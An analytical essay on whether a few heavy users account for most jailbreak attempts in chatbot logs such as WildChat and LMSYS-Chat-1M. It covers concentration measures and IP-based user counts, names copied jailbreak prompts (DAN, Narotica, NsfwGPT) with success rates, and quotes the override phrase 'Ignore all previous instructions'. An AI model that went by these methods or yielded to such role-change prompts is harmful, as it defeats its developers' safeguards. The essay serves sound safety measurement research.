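# How far a few persistent heavy users account for jailbreak attempts on chatbots

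## Counting jailbreak attempts by user instead of by message

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude produce something it has been trained to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. One common method is to tell the chatbot that it is playing a character who has no rules. Few people need to write their own jailbreaks. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, found that many of the jailbreaks in their collection of ChatGPT conversations were exact copies of prompts circulating online. Harmful requests are a broader category that includes any request for content the provider forbids, with or without a jailbreak.

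Much of the evidence on jailbreaks in ordinary use comes from chatbot logs, which store the text of each message and reply, usually the name of the model, and sometimes the time and some clue to who was typing. The simplest statistic to calculate from a log is the number of jailbreak attempts divided by the number of messages. This rate can be a badly misleading guide to how many people attempt jailbreaks, because one person can send a great many messages.

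### Two crowds with the same jailbreak rate

Imagine a service with 1,000 users who send 10,000 messages in a month, 500 of which are jailbreak attempts. Counting by message gives a rate of 5% whether 500 users make one attempt each or five users make 100 each. Counting by user shows that half the users tried to get round the rules in the first case, but only one in 200 did in the second.

Whether jailbreaks are concentrated or scattered affects what the provider can do about them. A prompt-level defence checks one message or conversation without regard to who sent it. An account-level defence collects evidence about a user over time and can lead to a warning or a ban. In the concentrated month, closing five accounts would end the jailbreaks, at least until the owners opened new ones. In the scattered month, the provider would have to act against half its customers, each for a single message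 that had already gone through.

Top share is one measure of how unevenly traffic is spread across users. It is the fraction of a given kind of traffic that comes from a set percentage of the most active users, such as the top 1%. In the invented service, the top 1% is ten people. They send ten of the 500 jailbreaks (2%) in the scattered month and all of them in the concentrated month.

The Gini coefficient, which economists use mostly for incomes, summarizes the inequality of a whole distribution in one number. It runs from 0, when every user sends the same number of jailbreaks, to almost 1, when one user sends them all. It equals the average difference between the counts of two users drawn at random (the same user may be drawn twice), divided by twice the mean count. The mean here is 0.5 jailbreaks per user in both months. In the scattered month, half of all draws pair a user who sent one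 with a user who sent none, so the average difference is 0.5 and the coefficient is 0.5 / (2 × 0.5) = 0.5. In the concentrated month, only 0.995% of draws pair a heavy user with a user who sent none, but the difference is then 100, so the average difference and the coefficient are both 0.995.

| | Scattered month | Concentrated month |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks as a share of messages | 5% | 5% |
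| Users who tried at least once | 50% | 0.5% |
| Share of jailbreaks from the top 1% of users | 2% | 100% |
| Gini coefficient, all users | 0.5 | 0.995 |
| Gini coefficient, only users who tried | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows why the choice of denominator matters. Among users who tried at least once, everyone sent one jailbreak in the scattered month and 100 in the concentrated month, so attempts are evenly distributed within each group and the difference in concentration disappears. A top share or a Gini coefficient means little unless the analyst states whether it covers all users or only those with at least one attempt.

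Each measure also has a limitation. Top share doesn't show how jailbreaks are distributed within the top group. If one user had sent 496 jailbreaks and four others one each, the top 1% would still account for 100%, but banning that one user would stop nearly as many jailbreaks as banning all five. The Gini coefficient can be similar for very different distributions. If 999 users sent one jailbreak each and the remaining user sent 999, the coefficient would be 0.499, almost the same as in the scattered month, even though every user tried and one sent half the jailbreaks. Because most users of most services never attempt a jailbreak, coefficients calculated over all users also tend to be close to 1, which makes them hard to compare.

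Repeat users can also make an estimate look more precise than it is. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used logs to estimate whether a refusal makes people abandon a conversation. One dataset held 29,936 conversations between 10,130 users and GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model. The estimate was statistically significant when Kireyev treated every conversation as independent. Grouping the conversations by user multiplied the standard error by 6.55, the largest increase in the study, and the result was no longer distinguishable from zero. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the nearly 30,000 conversations carried about as much information as 700 independent ones.

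These figures don't reflect what people ask for. If the concentrated month also had a sixth user, who sent one jailbreak asking how to culture a dangerous pathogen, while the five heavy users all wanted explicit fiction, the five would still account for 99.8% of the jailbreaks. But the provider would have most reason to worry about the sixth. Researchers therefore need to study separately how many people ever try, how much of the traffic the heaviest users produce, and how serious the requests are, because a finding on one is no evidence on the others.

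Automatic labels are only a rough guide to how serious a conversation is. For *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran OpenAI's moderation classifier over a million conversations from public chatbot sites. It flagged 54,427 conversations, 33,968 of them for sexual content. The researchers report these totals under five broad categories, which do not separate an erotic story from more serious sexual content. They also found many potentially harmful conversations that the classifier had missed.

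### Who counts as one user

Everything so far assumes that the analyst can tell users apart. There are four common ways to do this, and each can merge several people into one apparent user or split one person into several.

| Means of identification | How it merges people | How it splits one person |
|---|---|---|
| Login | A family or office shares an account | Someone opens several accounts, for instance after a ban |
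| Cookie (an identifier stored in the browser) | Several people share a computer | Someone deletes cookies or uses a second browser or phone |
| Hashed IP address | Many people sit behind one network or VPN | Addresses change; someone moves between networks or VPN servers |
| Group of near-identical prompts | Strangers copy the same text | Someone rewrites the prompt or changes the subject |

Merging tends to make traffic look more concentrated than it is, and splitting does the reverse. If the 500 curious users of the scattered month reached the service through five shared addresses, 100 to each, a count by address would show five very heavy users. If each heavy user of the concentrated month spread their attempts over ten addresses, the count would show 50 light users. The share of the top 1% would drop from 100% to 20%, but the Gini coefficient would fall only from 0.995 to about 0.95.

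Logins are usually the best of the four, but companies seldom publish them. Public logs rely mostly on hashed IP addresses. An IP address is the number under which a device or home network appears on the internet. Hashing converts it into a code, and a reader of the log sees only the code. The same address always gives the same code, so the code can stand in for a user in a log without accounts, but it has all the faults of the IP address.

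Counting users by IP address produces large errors. *One IP address, many users*, a post by Giotsas and Fayed for the internet company Cloudflare, explains that a single address may now represent hundreds or even thousands of people. One cause is the VPN, a service that relays its customers' traffic through its own addresses. Another is a technique by which internet providers put many subscribers behind one address without telling them. Much of Africa and of Central and Southeast Asia depends on this technique, so a count by address is more likely to mistake several people in those regions for one heavy user.

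Splitting one user into several is just as easy to find. In *Don't Count Me Out*, Mishra, Laperdrix and colleagues (2020) followed 2,230 desktop browsers for 111 days and recorded 34,488 distinct addresses, about 15 per browser. The average address lasted 9.3 days. But 87% of participants kept at least one address for more than a month, so somebody who always writes from home may well be counted as one user for a long time. The participants were volunteers who had installed a browser-tracking extension, and the study did not cover phones. Researchers who count infected computers have long had the same problem, and *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* (2016) cites earlier work in which changing addresses began to distort such counts after 24 hours. Finding persistent heavy users, who send many jailbreaks or harmful requests over days or months, requires counting over longer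 periods than that.

Ordinary web traffic is also concentrated among a small share of addresses. The trade outlet PPC Land (2026) reported on a Stanford-led study of one day of Cloudflare traffic, in which 5% of addresses sent 55% of all web requests after known bots were removed. At least 44% of addresses showed signs of more than one browser or device. If 5% of addresses sent half of all jailbreak attempts, that would be no more concentrated than ordinary browsing, and it would not by itself show that any one person was unusually active.

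Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, identified users by combining the IP address with the browser's preferred languages, type and version. This separates some people who share an address, but it counts one person's laptop and phone as two users. They were testing whether a provider could re-identify anonymous writers, and they argue that in that test such splitting can only make the success rate look too low. *PromptPrint* (2026), which also tries to recognise people by their prompts, likewise treats its results as a lower bound because addresses are shared and change. A concentration figure can't be treated as a lower bound, because errors in identifying users can make it either too high or too low.

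Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, used a blunter method on WildChat and removed addresses that looked shared. They dropped any address with more than three countries, states or languages, or more than 161 conversations. This removed 3,099 addresses and 677,000 conversations, roughly a fifth of the total. The rule is sensible for their study of how ordinary users change over time, though they concede that some users probably still share an address or are split across several. It would nearly ruin a study of heavy users, because it removes a person who really did hold 200 conversations along with the university networks.

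The remaining option is to ignore addresses and group similar prompts, treating each group as an inferred user. Pham and colleagues tested how well text alone can link conversations. Their method correctly re-identified at least one conversation for 50–75% of programmers working with coding agents, but for at most about 10% of users in WildChat. At the setting used for both figures, it also wrongly matched 10% of the people it should have left unmatched. Jailbreaks are hard to attribute this way because so many of them are copies. The same paragraph sent from 40 addresses may come from one determined person, 40 strangers who found it on the same forum, or a script. When Pham and colleagues manually checked conversations that shared their opening or closing text across several identities, they found that most came from bots.

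### The missing users in LMSYS-Chat-1M

LMSYS-Chat-1M, the log of a million conversations, has no user identifiers, which limits this kind of study. Zheng and colleagues collected it between April and August 2023 on a website where anyone could talk to 25 different models, free and without registering. They report 210,479 users, but they counted each distinct IP address as a user. The average is just under five conversations per address, which is compatible with almost any degree of concentration among users.

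Outsiders cannot go further, because the public release does not let them link conversations by user. Each record holds a conversation ID, the model's name, the text, the detected language and the output of the moderation classifier. Kireyev, who worked with the release, confirms that it has no user identifiers or timestamps. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, who wanted to follow people over time, noted its limited metadata and used WildChat in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026). So nobody can tell from the LMSYS files what share of users tried a jailbreak, what share of the attempts came from the top 1% of users, or whether a person who met a refusal in one conversation repeated the request in the next.

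Zheng and colleagues define a jailbreak "attempt" as any conversation in which the classifier flagged something the user wrote, which is looser than the definition of a jailbreak given above. By that definition, attempts made up 3.2% of conversations with Vicuna-13B, the site's default model, and 22.8% of those with the larger Vicuna-33B. Nearly all the flagged replies from the larger model were sexual. Thousands of people may have tried it after hearing that it wrote better erotica, or a handful of people, or a single script, may have submitted much the same prompt several thousand times. These explanations call for quite different responses, and it is impossible to tell from the released data which is right.

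Repeated text is the only remaining clue to which messages came from the same user, and it is weak evidence. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) found the prompt "Write a single dot and wait for my prompt" almost 1,000 times in the dataset and attributed it to automated access. It then removed exact duplicates of any opening message that appeared more than three times. This filters out scripts, but it also discards much of the evidence of one person resending the same jailbreak, or of many people copying a popular one. Kireyev is more careful and groups near-identical LMSYS prompts only to widen the margins of error, without assuming that each group is one person.

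LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) describes a smaller dataset from the same website, with 33,000 conversations from more than 13,000 users between April and June 2023. Unlike the larger release, it gives each conversation an anonymised user ID and a timestamp, so an analyst could at least count attempts per user. But it covers only conversations in which the visitor compared two models and voted on their answers, and Zheng and colleagues say that most of the site's users are hobbyists and researchers who want to try out the latest models. Such a user may send a jailbreak to see which model complies, with no interest in the answer. For longer histories, researchers have mostly had to use WildChat and its hashed IP addresses.

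## Seven copied jailbreak prompts in WildChat, counted by IP address

WildChat, unlike LMSYS-Chat-1M, gives a timestamp and a hashed IP address for every conversation, so researchers can follow one address for months. Zhao and colleagues collected the conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 by offering free access to ChatGPT through two chatbots, one using GPT-3.5 and the other GPT-4, on Hugging Face, a website where programmers share AI models and data. Visitors did not need an OpenAI account, but they had to agree to the publication of their conversations. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) reports that they were asked twice. The dataset contains 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 IP addresses, or about five per address.

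A free chatbot with no login doesn't attract a cross-section of the public. Gupta and colleagues suspect that some visitors came from countries that ban ChatGPT, and that others wanted explicit or prohibited content from the models. People evading a national ban often use VPNs, so some IP addresses in the log probably represent many visitors. People looking for forbidden content probably send more jailbreaks than ordinary ChatGPT users do. But anyone considering a serious crime had reason to avoid a chatbot whose owners planned to publish the conversations.

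### What the toxic label measures

Zhao and colleagues ran the log through OpenAI's moderation classifier and Detoxify, an open-source program that detects abusive and obscene text. Between them, the two flagged 10.46% of user messages. Of the messages that OpenAI's classifier flagged, 88.51% were sexual. The toxic label therefore mostly marks sexual content. It doesn't distinguish a plain request for an erotic story from a jailbreak pasted in to get one, and it may miss a politely worded jailbreak.

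The toxic label is more common on conversations than on single turns, because one flagged turn is enough to label the whole conversation toxic. In the English-language part of WildChat, Gupta and colleagues count 94,870 toxic conversations out of 573,453, or 17%, and 67,744 of the toxic ones involved fiction. The classifiers also miss a lot of toxic content. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues, 2026) found that many prompts in the "non-toxic" part of WildChat were erotic and explicit.

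### Seven prompts that people copied

Zhao and colleagues also picked out the seven most prominent jailbreak prompts in the log and counted how often each appeared, how many users sent it and how often it succeeded. A "user" here is an IP address, and a "success" is a reply that either classifier flagged. The last column shows the average number of uses per address.

| Prompt | Uses | Addresses | Success rate | Uses per address |
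|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narotica | 3,903 | 211 | 62% | 18.5 |
| Do Anything Now | 2,337 | 531 | 16% | 4.4 |
| NsfwGPT | 1,684 | 294 | 68% | 5.7 |
| EroticaChan | 883 | 88 | 66% | 10.0 |
| 4chan user | 408 | 56 | 61% | 7.3 |
| Alphabreak | 356 | 72 | 38% | 4.9 |
| JailMommy | 274 | 45 | 71% | 6.1 |
| All seven | 9,845 | at most 1,297 | 52% | at least 7.6 |

Narotica was used far more than any other prompt, but Do Anything Now (DAN) came from two and a half times as many IP addresses, and NsfwGPT also came from more addresses than Narotica. Narotica was sent an average of 18.5 times from each address where it appeared, while WildChat as a whole averages only five conversations per address.

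Three of the prompts, Narotica, NsfwGPT and EroticaChan, have names that suggest erotica. They account for 6,470 of the 9,845 uses, or 66%, so most of the uses probably came from people trying to get pornography from a chatbot that OpenAI had trained not to write it.

At most 1,297 addresses used at least one of the seven prompts, because that sum counts an address once for each of the seven prompts it sent. The minimum is 531, the number of addresses that sent DAN, which would be the true count only if every address that sent one of the other six prompts also sent DAN. The range is 0.26% to 0.63% of all WildChat addresses. These percentages don't show how many people try jailbreaks, because they leave out every other jailbreak and count addresses rather than people.

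The success rates are out of date because they describe GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as OpenAI ran them in 2023 and early 2024. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that newer models gave significantly less toxic replies, while users' attempts stayed about the same.

The rates are hard to compare with one another, even for their own time. A prompt that asks for erotica produces text that the classifiers are good at detecting. DAN is a general-purpose jailbreak that tells ChatGPT to play an assistant without restrictions. If someone used it to get instructions for picking a lock, neither classifier was likely to flag the reply. The 16% may therefore understate how often DAN worked.

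Taken at face value, the 16% figure means that about 370 of DAN's 2,337 uses got flagged replies. Even if each of those replies went to a different address, about 160 of the 531 addresses that tried DAN never got one. DAN and Alphabreak, the two prompts with the lowest success rates, also have the fewest uses per address. One explanation is that people try a famous jailbreak a few times, give up when it fails, and keep using one that works. If so, many of the heaviest users were reusing a prompt that worked for them, not retrying one that failed. But seven prompts are very few to base a pattern on, and people who want erotica may come back more often than people who want to see whether DAN works.

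### What the averages leave out

Like the average for LMSYS-Chat-1M, Narotica's average of 18.5 uses per address is consistent with almost any distribution. If all 211 Narotica addresses had sent the prompt 18 or 19 times, the busiest two, roughly the top 1%, would have produced 1% of the uses. The row in Zhao and colleagues' table would be the same if 210 addresses had sent it once and the remaining one 3,693 times, but that single address would then have produced 95% of the uses.

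Other WildChat data suggest that the lopsided case is closer to the truth. Deshmukh and colleagues collected 275,635 story prompts from 14,404 addresses in a later, larger release. The average was 19 per address, almost the same as for Narotica, but the median was two, and a small group of very heavy fiction users pulled the average up. Narotica's use may well have been similarly skewed, but the published table isn't enough to confirm it.

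The table gives only one exact figure for top share. The top 1% of WildChat addresses, about 2,047 of them, accounted for all 9,845 uses, since at most 1,297 addresses used any of the seven prompts. This figure is nearly useless because it only restates that most addresses never used them.

Narotica alone gives a slightly better result. Its 211 addresses produced 40% of all uses of the seven prompts, so the busiest 211 addresses produced at least 40%. Those 211 are a sixth of all the addresses that used any of the prompts if no address tried more than one, and a larger fraction if many did. A sixth of addresses producing 40% of uses would be fairly mild concentration, but the true concentration could be far higher.

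No published study appears to give the share of jailbreak attempts that came from the heaviest users across all of WildChat or any other complete chatbot log. The natural comparison for such a figure is ordinary use of WildChat, which is also concentrated among heavy users. Zhu and colleagues studied 211,414 WildChat sessions that opened with a request. They found 2,032 long-term users, each with at least ten sessions spread over at least 15 days, who accounted for 59,017 of the sessions, or 28%.

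### Jailbreaks outside the seven

The seven prompts are only the ones that Zhao and colleagues judged most prominent. WildChat has more than 2.5 million user turns, and 10.46% of them were flagged. That is more than 260,000 turns, compared with 9,845 uses of the seven prompts. Many of the flagged turns were no doubt plain requests with no jailbreak, but they could also include a large number of jailbreaks that people wrote themselves, adapted, or copied from less popular sources.

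Some jailbreaks also have no fixed text to search for. *JailbreakHunter* (2024) describes a tool for finding jailbreaks in large collections of conversations. In one trial, a jailbreak researcher found a conversation in which the first, second and eleventh messages resembled known jailbreak prompts. In other conversations, users told ChatGPT to answer "as horny" and insisted when it began to refuse. A search for exact copies would miss much of this. It would also miss a user who rewrites a jailbreak every day for months, and that user may be the most persistent one in the log.

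Searching for stock phrases instead of whole prompts causes a different error, because it counts ordinary requests as jailbreaks. "Ignore all previous instructions" is a classic jailbreak opening. Hicke and Tomlinson list the ten most common templates in an extended release called WildChat-4.8M, where a template is a long opening that many conversations share word for word. Three of the ten contain the phrase. One asks for descriptions of films in Russian, and the other two process job advertisements. Together they account for 72,825 conversations, so a search for the phrase alone would add more than seven times as many false jailbreaks as there are uses of the seven real prompts.

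A proper count also requires a full version of WildChat, because the standard public versions leave out any conversation with even one turn flagged as toxic. Zhao and colleagues define a successful use of Narotica as one with a flagged reply, so a researcher using a standard version would find the failures but almost none of the roughly 5,100 successes. Deshmukh and colleagues used a full version of the larger release, with 4,743,336 conversations.

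Removing repeated text deletes the evidence of copied and resent jailbreaks even from the full version of WildChat, as it does in LMSYS-Chat-1M. *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights* (2025) cut about 990,000 WildChat conversations to about 520,000 by deleting near-duplicates. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) discarded any conversation whose opening message contained a seven-word sequence that appeared more than 100 times in the data. That cut the English conversations in the non-toxic version from 474,405 to 301,396.

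### Who was behind the busiest addresses

In WildChat-4.8M, any measure of concentration depends heavily on whether an IP address represents one person or many. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) gives the dataset's dates as 9 April 2023 to 31 July 2025. Hicke and Tomlinson dropped 3,099 addresses that they thought were likely to be shared networks, and their 677,000 conversations. These addresses were 0.17% of the total but accounted for 21% of the conversations. They averaged 218 conversations each, compared with 1.4 for the other 1.83 million addresses.

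Just 0.17% of IP addresses produced at least 21% of the traffic, but these figures describe users only if each address was one person.

| What the 3,099 addresses were | Users behind them | Share of all users | Share of all conversations | Conversations per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person each | 3,099 | 0.17% | 21% | 218 |
| Networks of 100 people each | 309,900 | 14% | 21% | 2.2 |
| Scripts, which the analyst excludes | 0 | 0% | 0% | none |

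All three are plausible. Over the nearly 28 months of the log, 218 conversations is about one every four days, which an enthusiastic person could easily manage. A university or a VPN server could just as easily have 100 visitors who each tried the chatbot twice. The list is surely a mixture, and Hicke and Tomlinson's cut-off of 161 conversations can't separate its parts, because they chose it from the distribution of conversation counts, as the highest count that at least ten addresses shared.

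Scripts are the hardest to handle, because they don't always come from busy addresses. Hicke and Tomlinson called a conversation templated if at least 100 conversations in the dataset began with the same 500 characters. They found 774 templates, which covered 39% of the dataset. The most common one, with 200,698 conversations, instructed the model to play a character called Zexy in group chats on Blockman Go, a gaming platform. If one developer ran that bot, a single user produced 6% of the dataset.

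A count by address might not reveal that developer. After September 2024, surges in templated traffic coincided with surges in the number of addresses, and the proportion of conversations from returning addresses fell. This suggests that scripts were reaching the chatbot through many addresses, each of which looked like a casual visitor. Traffic in the log would then seem less concentrated than it was. Hicke and Tomlinson therefore left everything from September 2024 onwards out of their main analysis.

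Hicke and Tomlinson didn't set out to study jailbreaks, and their data are poorly suited to it. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* reports that the public version of WildChat-4.8M has 3.20 million conversations, after the removal of 1.54 million toxic ones. The conversations that Hicke and Tomlinson kept and dropped also total 3.20 million. So the 21% comes from a log that was already missing a third of its original conversations, including most of the successful erotic jailbreaks.

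The uncertainty about addresses still applies to the seven prompts, because the published figures fit very different numbers of users equally well. If five of the 211 Narotica addresses were VPN servers with 100 Narotica users each, the prompt had 706 users, and the average falls from 18.5 uses per address to 5.5 per person. If each person instead used ten addresses, which is quite possible given how often addresses changed in the study by Mishra and colleagues, 21 people sent Narotica about 185 times each.

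Merging addresses that sent near-identical prompts, as Deshmukh and colleagues do for stories, would probably mean counting all 211 senders of Narotica as one user.

Reading the conversations would work better. *WILDVIS* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a search tool that lists every conversation from one hashed address. Deng and colleagues used it to retrieve 15 conversations from one user whom an earlier study of journalists had described. Another address appeared to belong to an immigration service firm, where several employees may well have shared a connection. The researchers intend the tool for exploration, not final counts, but 211 addresses are few enough to check by hand. Nobody seems to have published the results of such a check.

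### Heavy users of Bing Copilot

Hicke and Tomlinson had better information about users in their main dataset, which comes from Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024, because they could identify people by login and cookie. Most people used Copilot on only a few days. To study the small minority who used it on many, the researchers sampled about 250 users for each number of active days from one to 49, and about 250 more who were active on 50 days or more. Because the sample deliberately overrepresents heavy users, it can't show what share of Copilot's traffic they produced.

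On Copilot, people who came on more days also held more conversations per day and wrote more messages in each. In WildChat, one-day visitors differed from everyone else, but the pattern did not continue among people who came on two or more days. Hicke and Tomlinson think their reliance on IP addresses to identify users may be part of the reason. Several people can share one address and one person can use several, and both blur the difference between heavy and light users.

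The other part of the explanation is that even WildChat's light users were unusual. Among addresses active on ten days or fewer, 14.5% of conversations were about programming and 21.6% were creative writing, compared with 5.1% and 3.5% for Copilot users with the same level of activity. Even Copilot's heaviest group, active on 26 days or more, reached only 8.9% and 6.4%. In their choice of subject, WildChat's light users were therefore closer to Copilot's heaviest users than to its light ones. This makes WildChat a poor guide to how often the general public returns to a jailbreak.

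Hicke and Tomlinson did not classify jailbreaks or refusals on either service. Their closest category is pornography, which made up 0.6% of conversations in Copilot's least active group and about 0.2% in its most active. But in WildChat, it made up 0.4% in the least active group and about 0.7% in the most active, even with toxic conversations excluded. Both differences are small, and the WildChat figures include only sexual material that the classifiers failed to flag.

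## The heaviest users of fiction and explicit content in WildChat

Most uses of the seven copied jailbreaks probably came from people who wanted erotica. Erotica is part of a much larger body of fiction in WildChat, and Gupta and colleagues measured how much of that fiction came from its heaviest users. Their study was about how people read and write stories, not about jailbreaks. But unlike the counts for the seven prompts, their figures can be used to estimate how much of the log's toxic-labelled traffic came from a small group.

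### Finding the fiction

Gupta and colleagues began with the 573,453 English conversations in the first WildChat release. They searched for the words "story", "dialogue", "script" and "scene" and got 200,334 hits, but "script" also matches requests for computer code, and many people ask for fiction without using any of the four words. So they set aside conversations with typical non-fiction terms, such as "python" or "cover letter", then gave a small OpenAI model the first three exchanges of each remaining conversation and asked it whether the user wanted fiction, fan fiction or sexually explicit material. They counted anything imaginative or speculative as fiction, including role-play and a question about how a television character's life might have gone differently.

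The three researchers also labelled 300 random conversations by hand. When the model labelled a conversation as fiction, it was right 97% of the time, and it found 94% of the fiction. For explicit material the figures were 84% and 69%, but these are rough because only about one English conversation in ten is explicit, so a random 300 would contain about 30.

| Label | All English conversations | Fiction conversations | Fiction as a share of the label |
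|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 573,453 | 195,271 | 34% |
| Toxic | 94,870 | 67,744 | 71% |
| Explicit | 57,724 | 52,231 | 90% |

By these labels, users in WildChat who wanted sexual content nearly always asked for a story or a role-play. The explicit label is closer to a count of harmful requests than the toxic label is, because it records what the user was trying to get, even if the chatbot refused.

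### Two percent of the users, 80% of the fiction

The top 2% of fiction users produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations. Gupta and colleagues estimate that 10,082 people asked for fiction, so the top 2% is about 200 people. They had at least 156,217 fiction conversations, or roughly 770 each. The other fiction users averaged fewer than four, and more than half of all fiction users had just one. The top 200 users' fiction conversations make up at least 27% of all English conversations in the log.

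When Gupta and colleagues kept only one conversation per user, the share of fiction fell from 34% of all conversations to 7.1%. The lower figure better reflects how common fiction is among users, but the share who ever asked for a story is probably higher than 7.1%. In a random draw, a user with one story among twenty conversations has only a one-in-twenty chance of being counted as a fiction user.

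*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak et al., 2024), a study of the personal information people reveal to chatbots, had already reported the same effect. It used GPT-4 to sort WildChat conversations into 21 tasks. Writing stories and scripts was the most common task in a sample of 1,000 conversations drawn without regard to user. In a sample of 5,000 with one conversation per IP address, it came fifth, behind explanation, information retrieval, writing code and editing text. The paper attributes the difference to a few very heavy users.

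However, the address limit may not explain the whole drop. The larger sample also left out conversations that opened with the same 20 characters as another, which removes repeated stories even when they come from different addresses. The two studies also aren't independent, since Antoniak worked on both and both use WildChat.

Heavy users can also distort a ranking. *Doki Doki Literature Club!*, a 2017 video game, is the most common source of fan fiction in the log, with 22,381 conversations compared with 5,204 for the runner-up. When only one conversation per user is counted, it falls far down the list, and *Game of Thrones* and Pokémon are among the top sources. Heavy users can also distort the ranking of the seven jailbreak prompts, which has Narotica at the top, because it is based on number of uses.

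### From 12,947 addresses to 10,082 users

The fiction came from 12,947 hashed IP addresses. Gupta and colleagues treated two addresses as one user if both were in the same state and had sent similar prompts of more than 30 characters. They judged similarity with software that converts each prompt into numbers representing its meaning and groups prompts whose numbers are close together. This method links the addresses of someone who works on the same story at home and at the library, but not those of someone who writes about different things in each place or whose VPN makes one address appear to be in another state.

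Matches also form chains. If address A shares one prompt with address B, and B shares a different prompt with address C, all three count as one user, even if A and C have nothing in common. Gupta and colleagues warn that the method can merge too many addresses when people use templates, and copied jailbreaks are templates. Two strangers in California who both pasted Narotica could count as one person, and all their other stories would be attributed to that person.

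Wrong merges make the fiction look more concentrated than it was, but the effect is limited. Merging reduced the count by 2,865. If every merge was wrong and all of them fell within the top 2%, the 200 heaviest users would be about 3,067 separate addresses, or 24% of the total, and would still account for 80% of the fiction. That would be fairly ordinary inequality rather than the work of a tiny group. This scenario is unlikely, because the heavy users whom Gupta and colleagues describe in detail kept returning to the same characters in ways that strangers with a shared template would not.

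Deshmukh and colleagues traced how people revise story prompts in the larger WildChat release and grouped the successive versions into 24,291 families. The median inferred user had one family, but one user had 5,560, or 23% of the total. Because the study merges addresses without requiring the same state, that user may be one extremely prolific writer or many people who used the same popular template.

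### A minimum for the toxic-labelled conversations

Gupta and colleagues do not break the toxic label down by user, but their totals are enough to calculate a minimum share for the heaviest users. If the top 2%, about 200 users, produced at least 80% of the 195,271 fiction conversations, everyone else produced at most 39,054. Even if all of those were labelled toxic, the top 2% must have produced the remaining 28,690 of the 67,744 toxic fiction conversations. That is at least 42% of the toxic-labelled fiction and at least 30% of all toxic-labelled English conversations.

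The true share is probably much higher, because the minimum assumes that every light user's story set off the classifiers.

| Assumption about everyone else's fiction | Toxic fiction from the top 2% | Share of toxic fiction | Share of all toxic English conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it is toxic | 28,690 | 42% | 30% |
| It is toxic as often as the top 2%'s | 54,195 | 80% | 57% |
| None of it is toxic | 67,744 | 100% | 71% |

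These percentages are calculated from published totals; Gupta and colleagues did not report them. They leave out any toxic conversations the 200 users had that were not fiction. The same subtraction for the explicit label gives a minimum of 13,177 conversations, or 25% of explicit fiction and 23% of all explicit English conversations.

The "two percent" is slightly ambiguous. In another calculation, Gupta and colleagues define power users as the top 2% of the 4,413 users who had at least two fiction conversations, or 88 people. If the 80% figure also describes those 88, the concentration is even greater. The minimum still holds for the top 200, because they include the 88.

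These figures are based on toxic labels, which don't identify jailbreaks, so none of them measures the heaviest users' share of jailbreaks. The label also covers more than sexual content. In the larger release, Deshmukh and colleagues found it on 67.9% of story prompts, while their own classifier marked only 43.5% as explicit.

Deshmukh and colleagues also used a model to look for jailbreak text in the story prompts that people revised. Of 165,846 changes, 11,575 (7%) were to a prompt in which it found some. The model made mistakes and could easily have missed an unusual jailbreak, but most of the rewriting seems to have involved no jailbreak.

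### One story for months, or many in turn

Gupta and colleagues describe two patterns among the heavy users. "Infinite story demanders" ask for the same story, or nearly the same one, for months. "Story cyclers" work on one story for a while, switch to another, and often return to the first. The researchers took the idea from Karl Berglund's study of audiobook listeners, in which one person played the same three thrillers in order, over and over, for an average of more than five hours a day.

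The most prolific fiction user in the log is a demander who, over several months, began thousands of conversations with nearly the same scene from *Doki Doki Literature Club!* fan fiction. In most versions, a medical emergency interrupts a club meeting, and the characters look for a phone to call an ambulance. The prompt often stops partway through a line of dialogue, and the chatbot finishes the scene a little differently each time. After several restarts, the user would usually add part of a reply to the prompt and continue from there, presumably because they liked that version.

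One of the story cyclers held more than 900 conversations in eleven months, most of them within a few weeks. In dozens of them, the user asked for versions of a story in which a news editor and a journalist travel back to 1994, she to prevent her parents' forced marriage and he to solve a murder. The versions differ on whether a scarf she buys at a market is magical. In between, the user asked for a poem about blue skies and a fake news article about a milkshake that poisons people, and neither these requests nor the stories need a jailbreak.

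Gupta and colleagues measured repetition by sorting each user's opening prompts into groups of near-duplicates. A user whose 100 conversations fall into 15 groups has a repetition rate of 85%. The ten most prolific users had this rate, which means they seldom started anything new. The average was 69% for the 88 power users and 42% for everyone with at least two fiction conversations. Part of this difference is built into the measure, because a user with two conversations can't score above 50%, while one with a thousand can reach 99.9%.

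Repeated prompts alone can't identify persistent jailbreakers. A user may send the same text again in a new conversation because a jailbreak has just failed, or because they enjoyed a story and want another version. To distinguish the two, the analyst has to check whether the chatbot answered or refused.

### Heavy use and attack

Heavy use of WildChat may simply reflect enthusiasm rather than determination to break the chatbot's rules. The site was free and anonymous and did not have the usage limits of an ordinary ChatGPT account, so a person with one favourite story could request it a thousand times. Anonymity probably also made people more willing to ask for things they found embarrassing. If so, the 80% figure reflects what a few enthusiasts do when nothing stops them, and is weak evidence about people who set out to defeat a safeguard.

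Deshmukh and colleagues compared explicit and non-explicit stories by the same users and found that the explicit ones went through 1.78 times as many versions. If refusals caused this difference, it should disappear among stories that the chatbot never refused, but the ratio fell only to 1.54. They interpret this as a sign of sustained interest.

But a provider may reasonably care about what people ask for as well as why. OpenAI had trained these models not to write pornography, so a user who asked for it 700 times made 700 harmful requests, however innocent the motive. Some of the heavy users may also have come to WildChat to avoid being banned. Mireshghallah and colleagues suggest that people may have used the site for jailbreaking and erotic stories so that OpenAI would not ban their own IP addresses. If they are right, WildChat is useful for observing persistent heavy users but unreliable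 for estimating how common they are.

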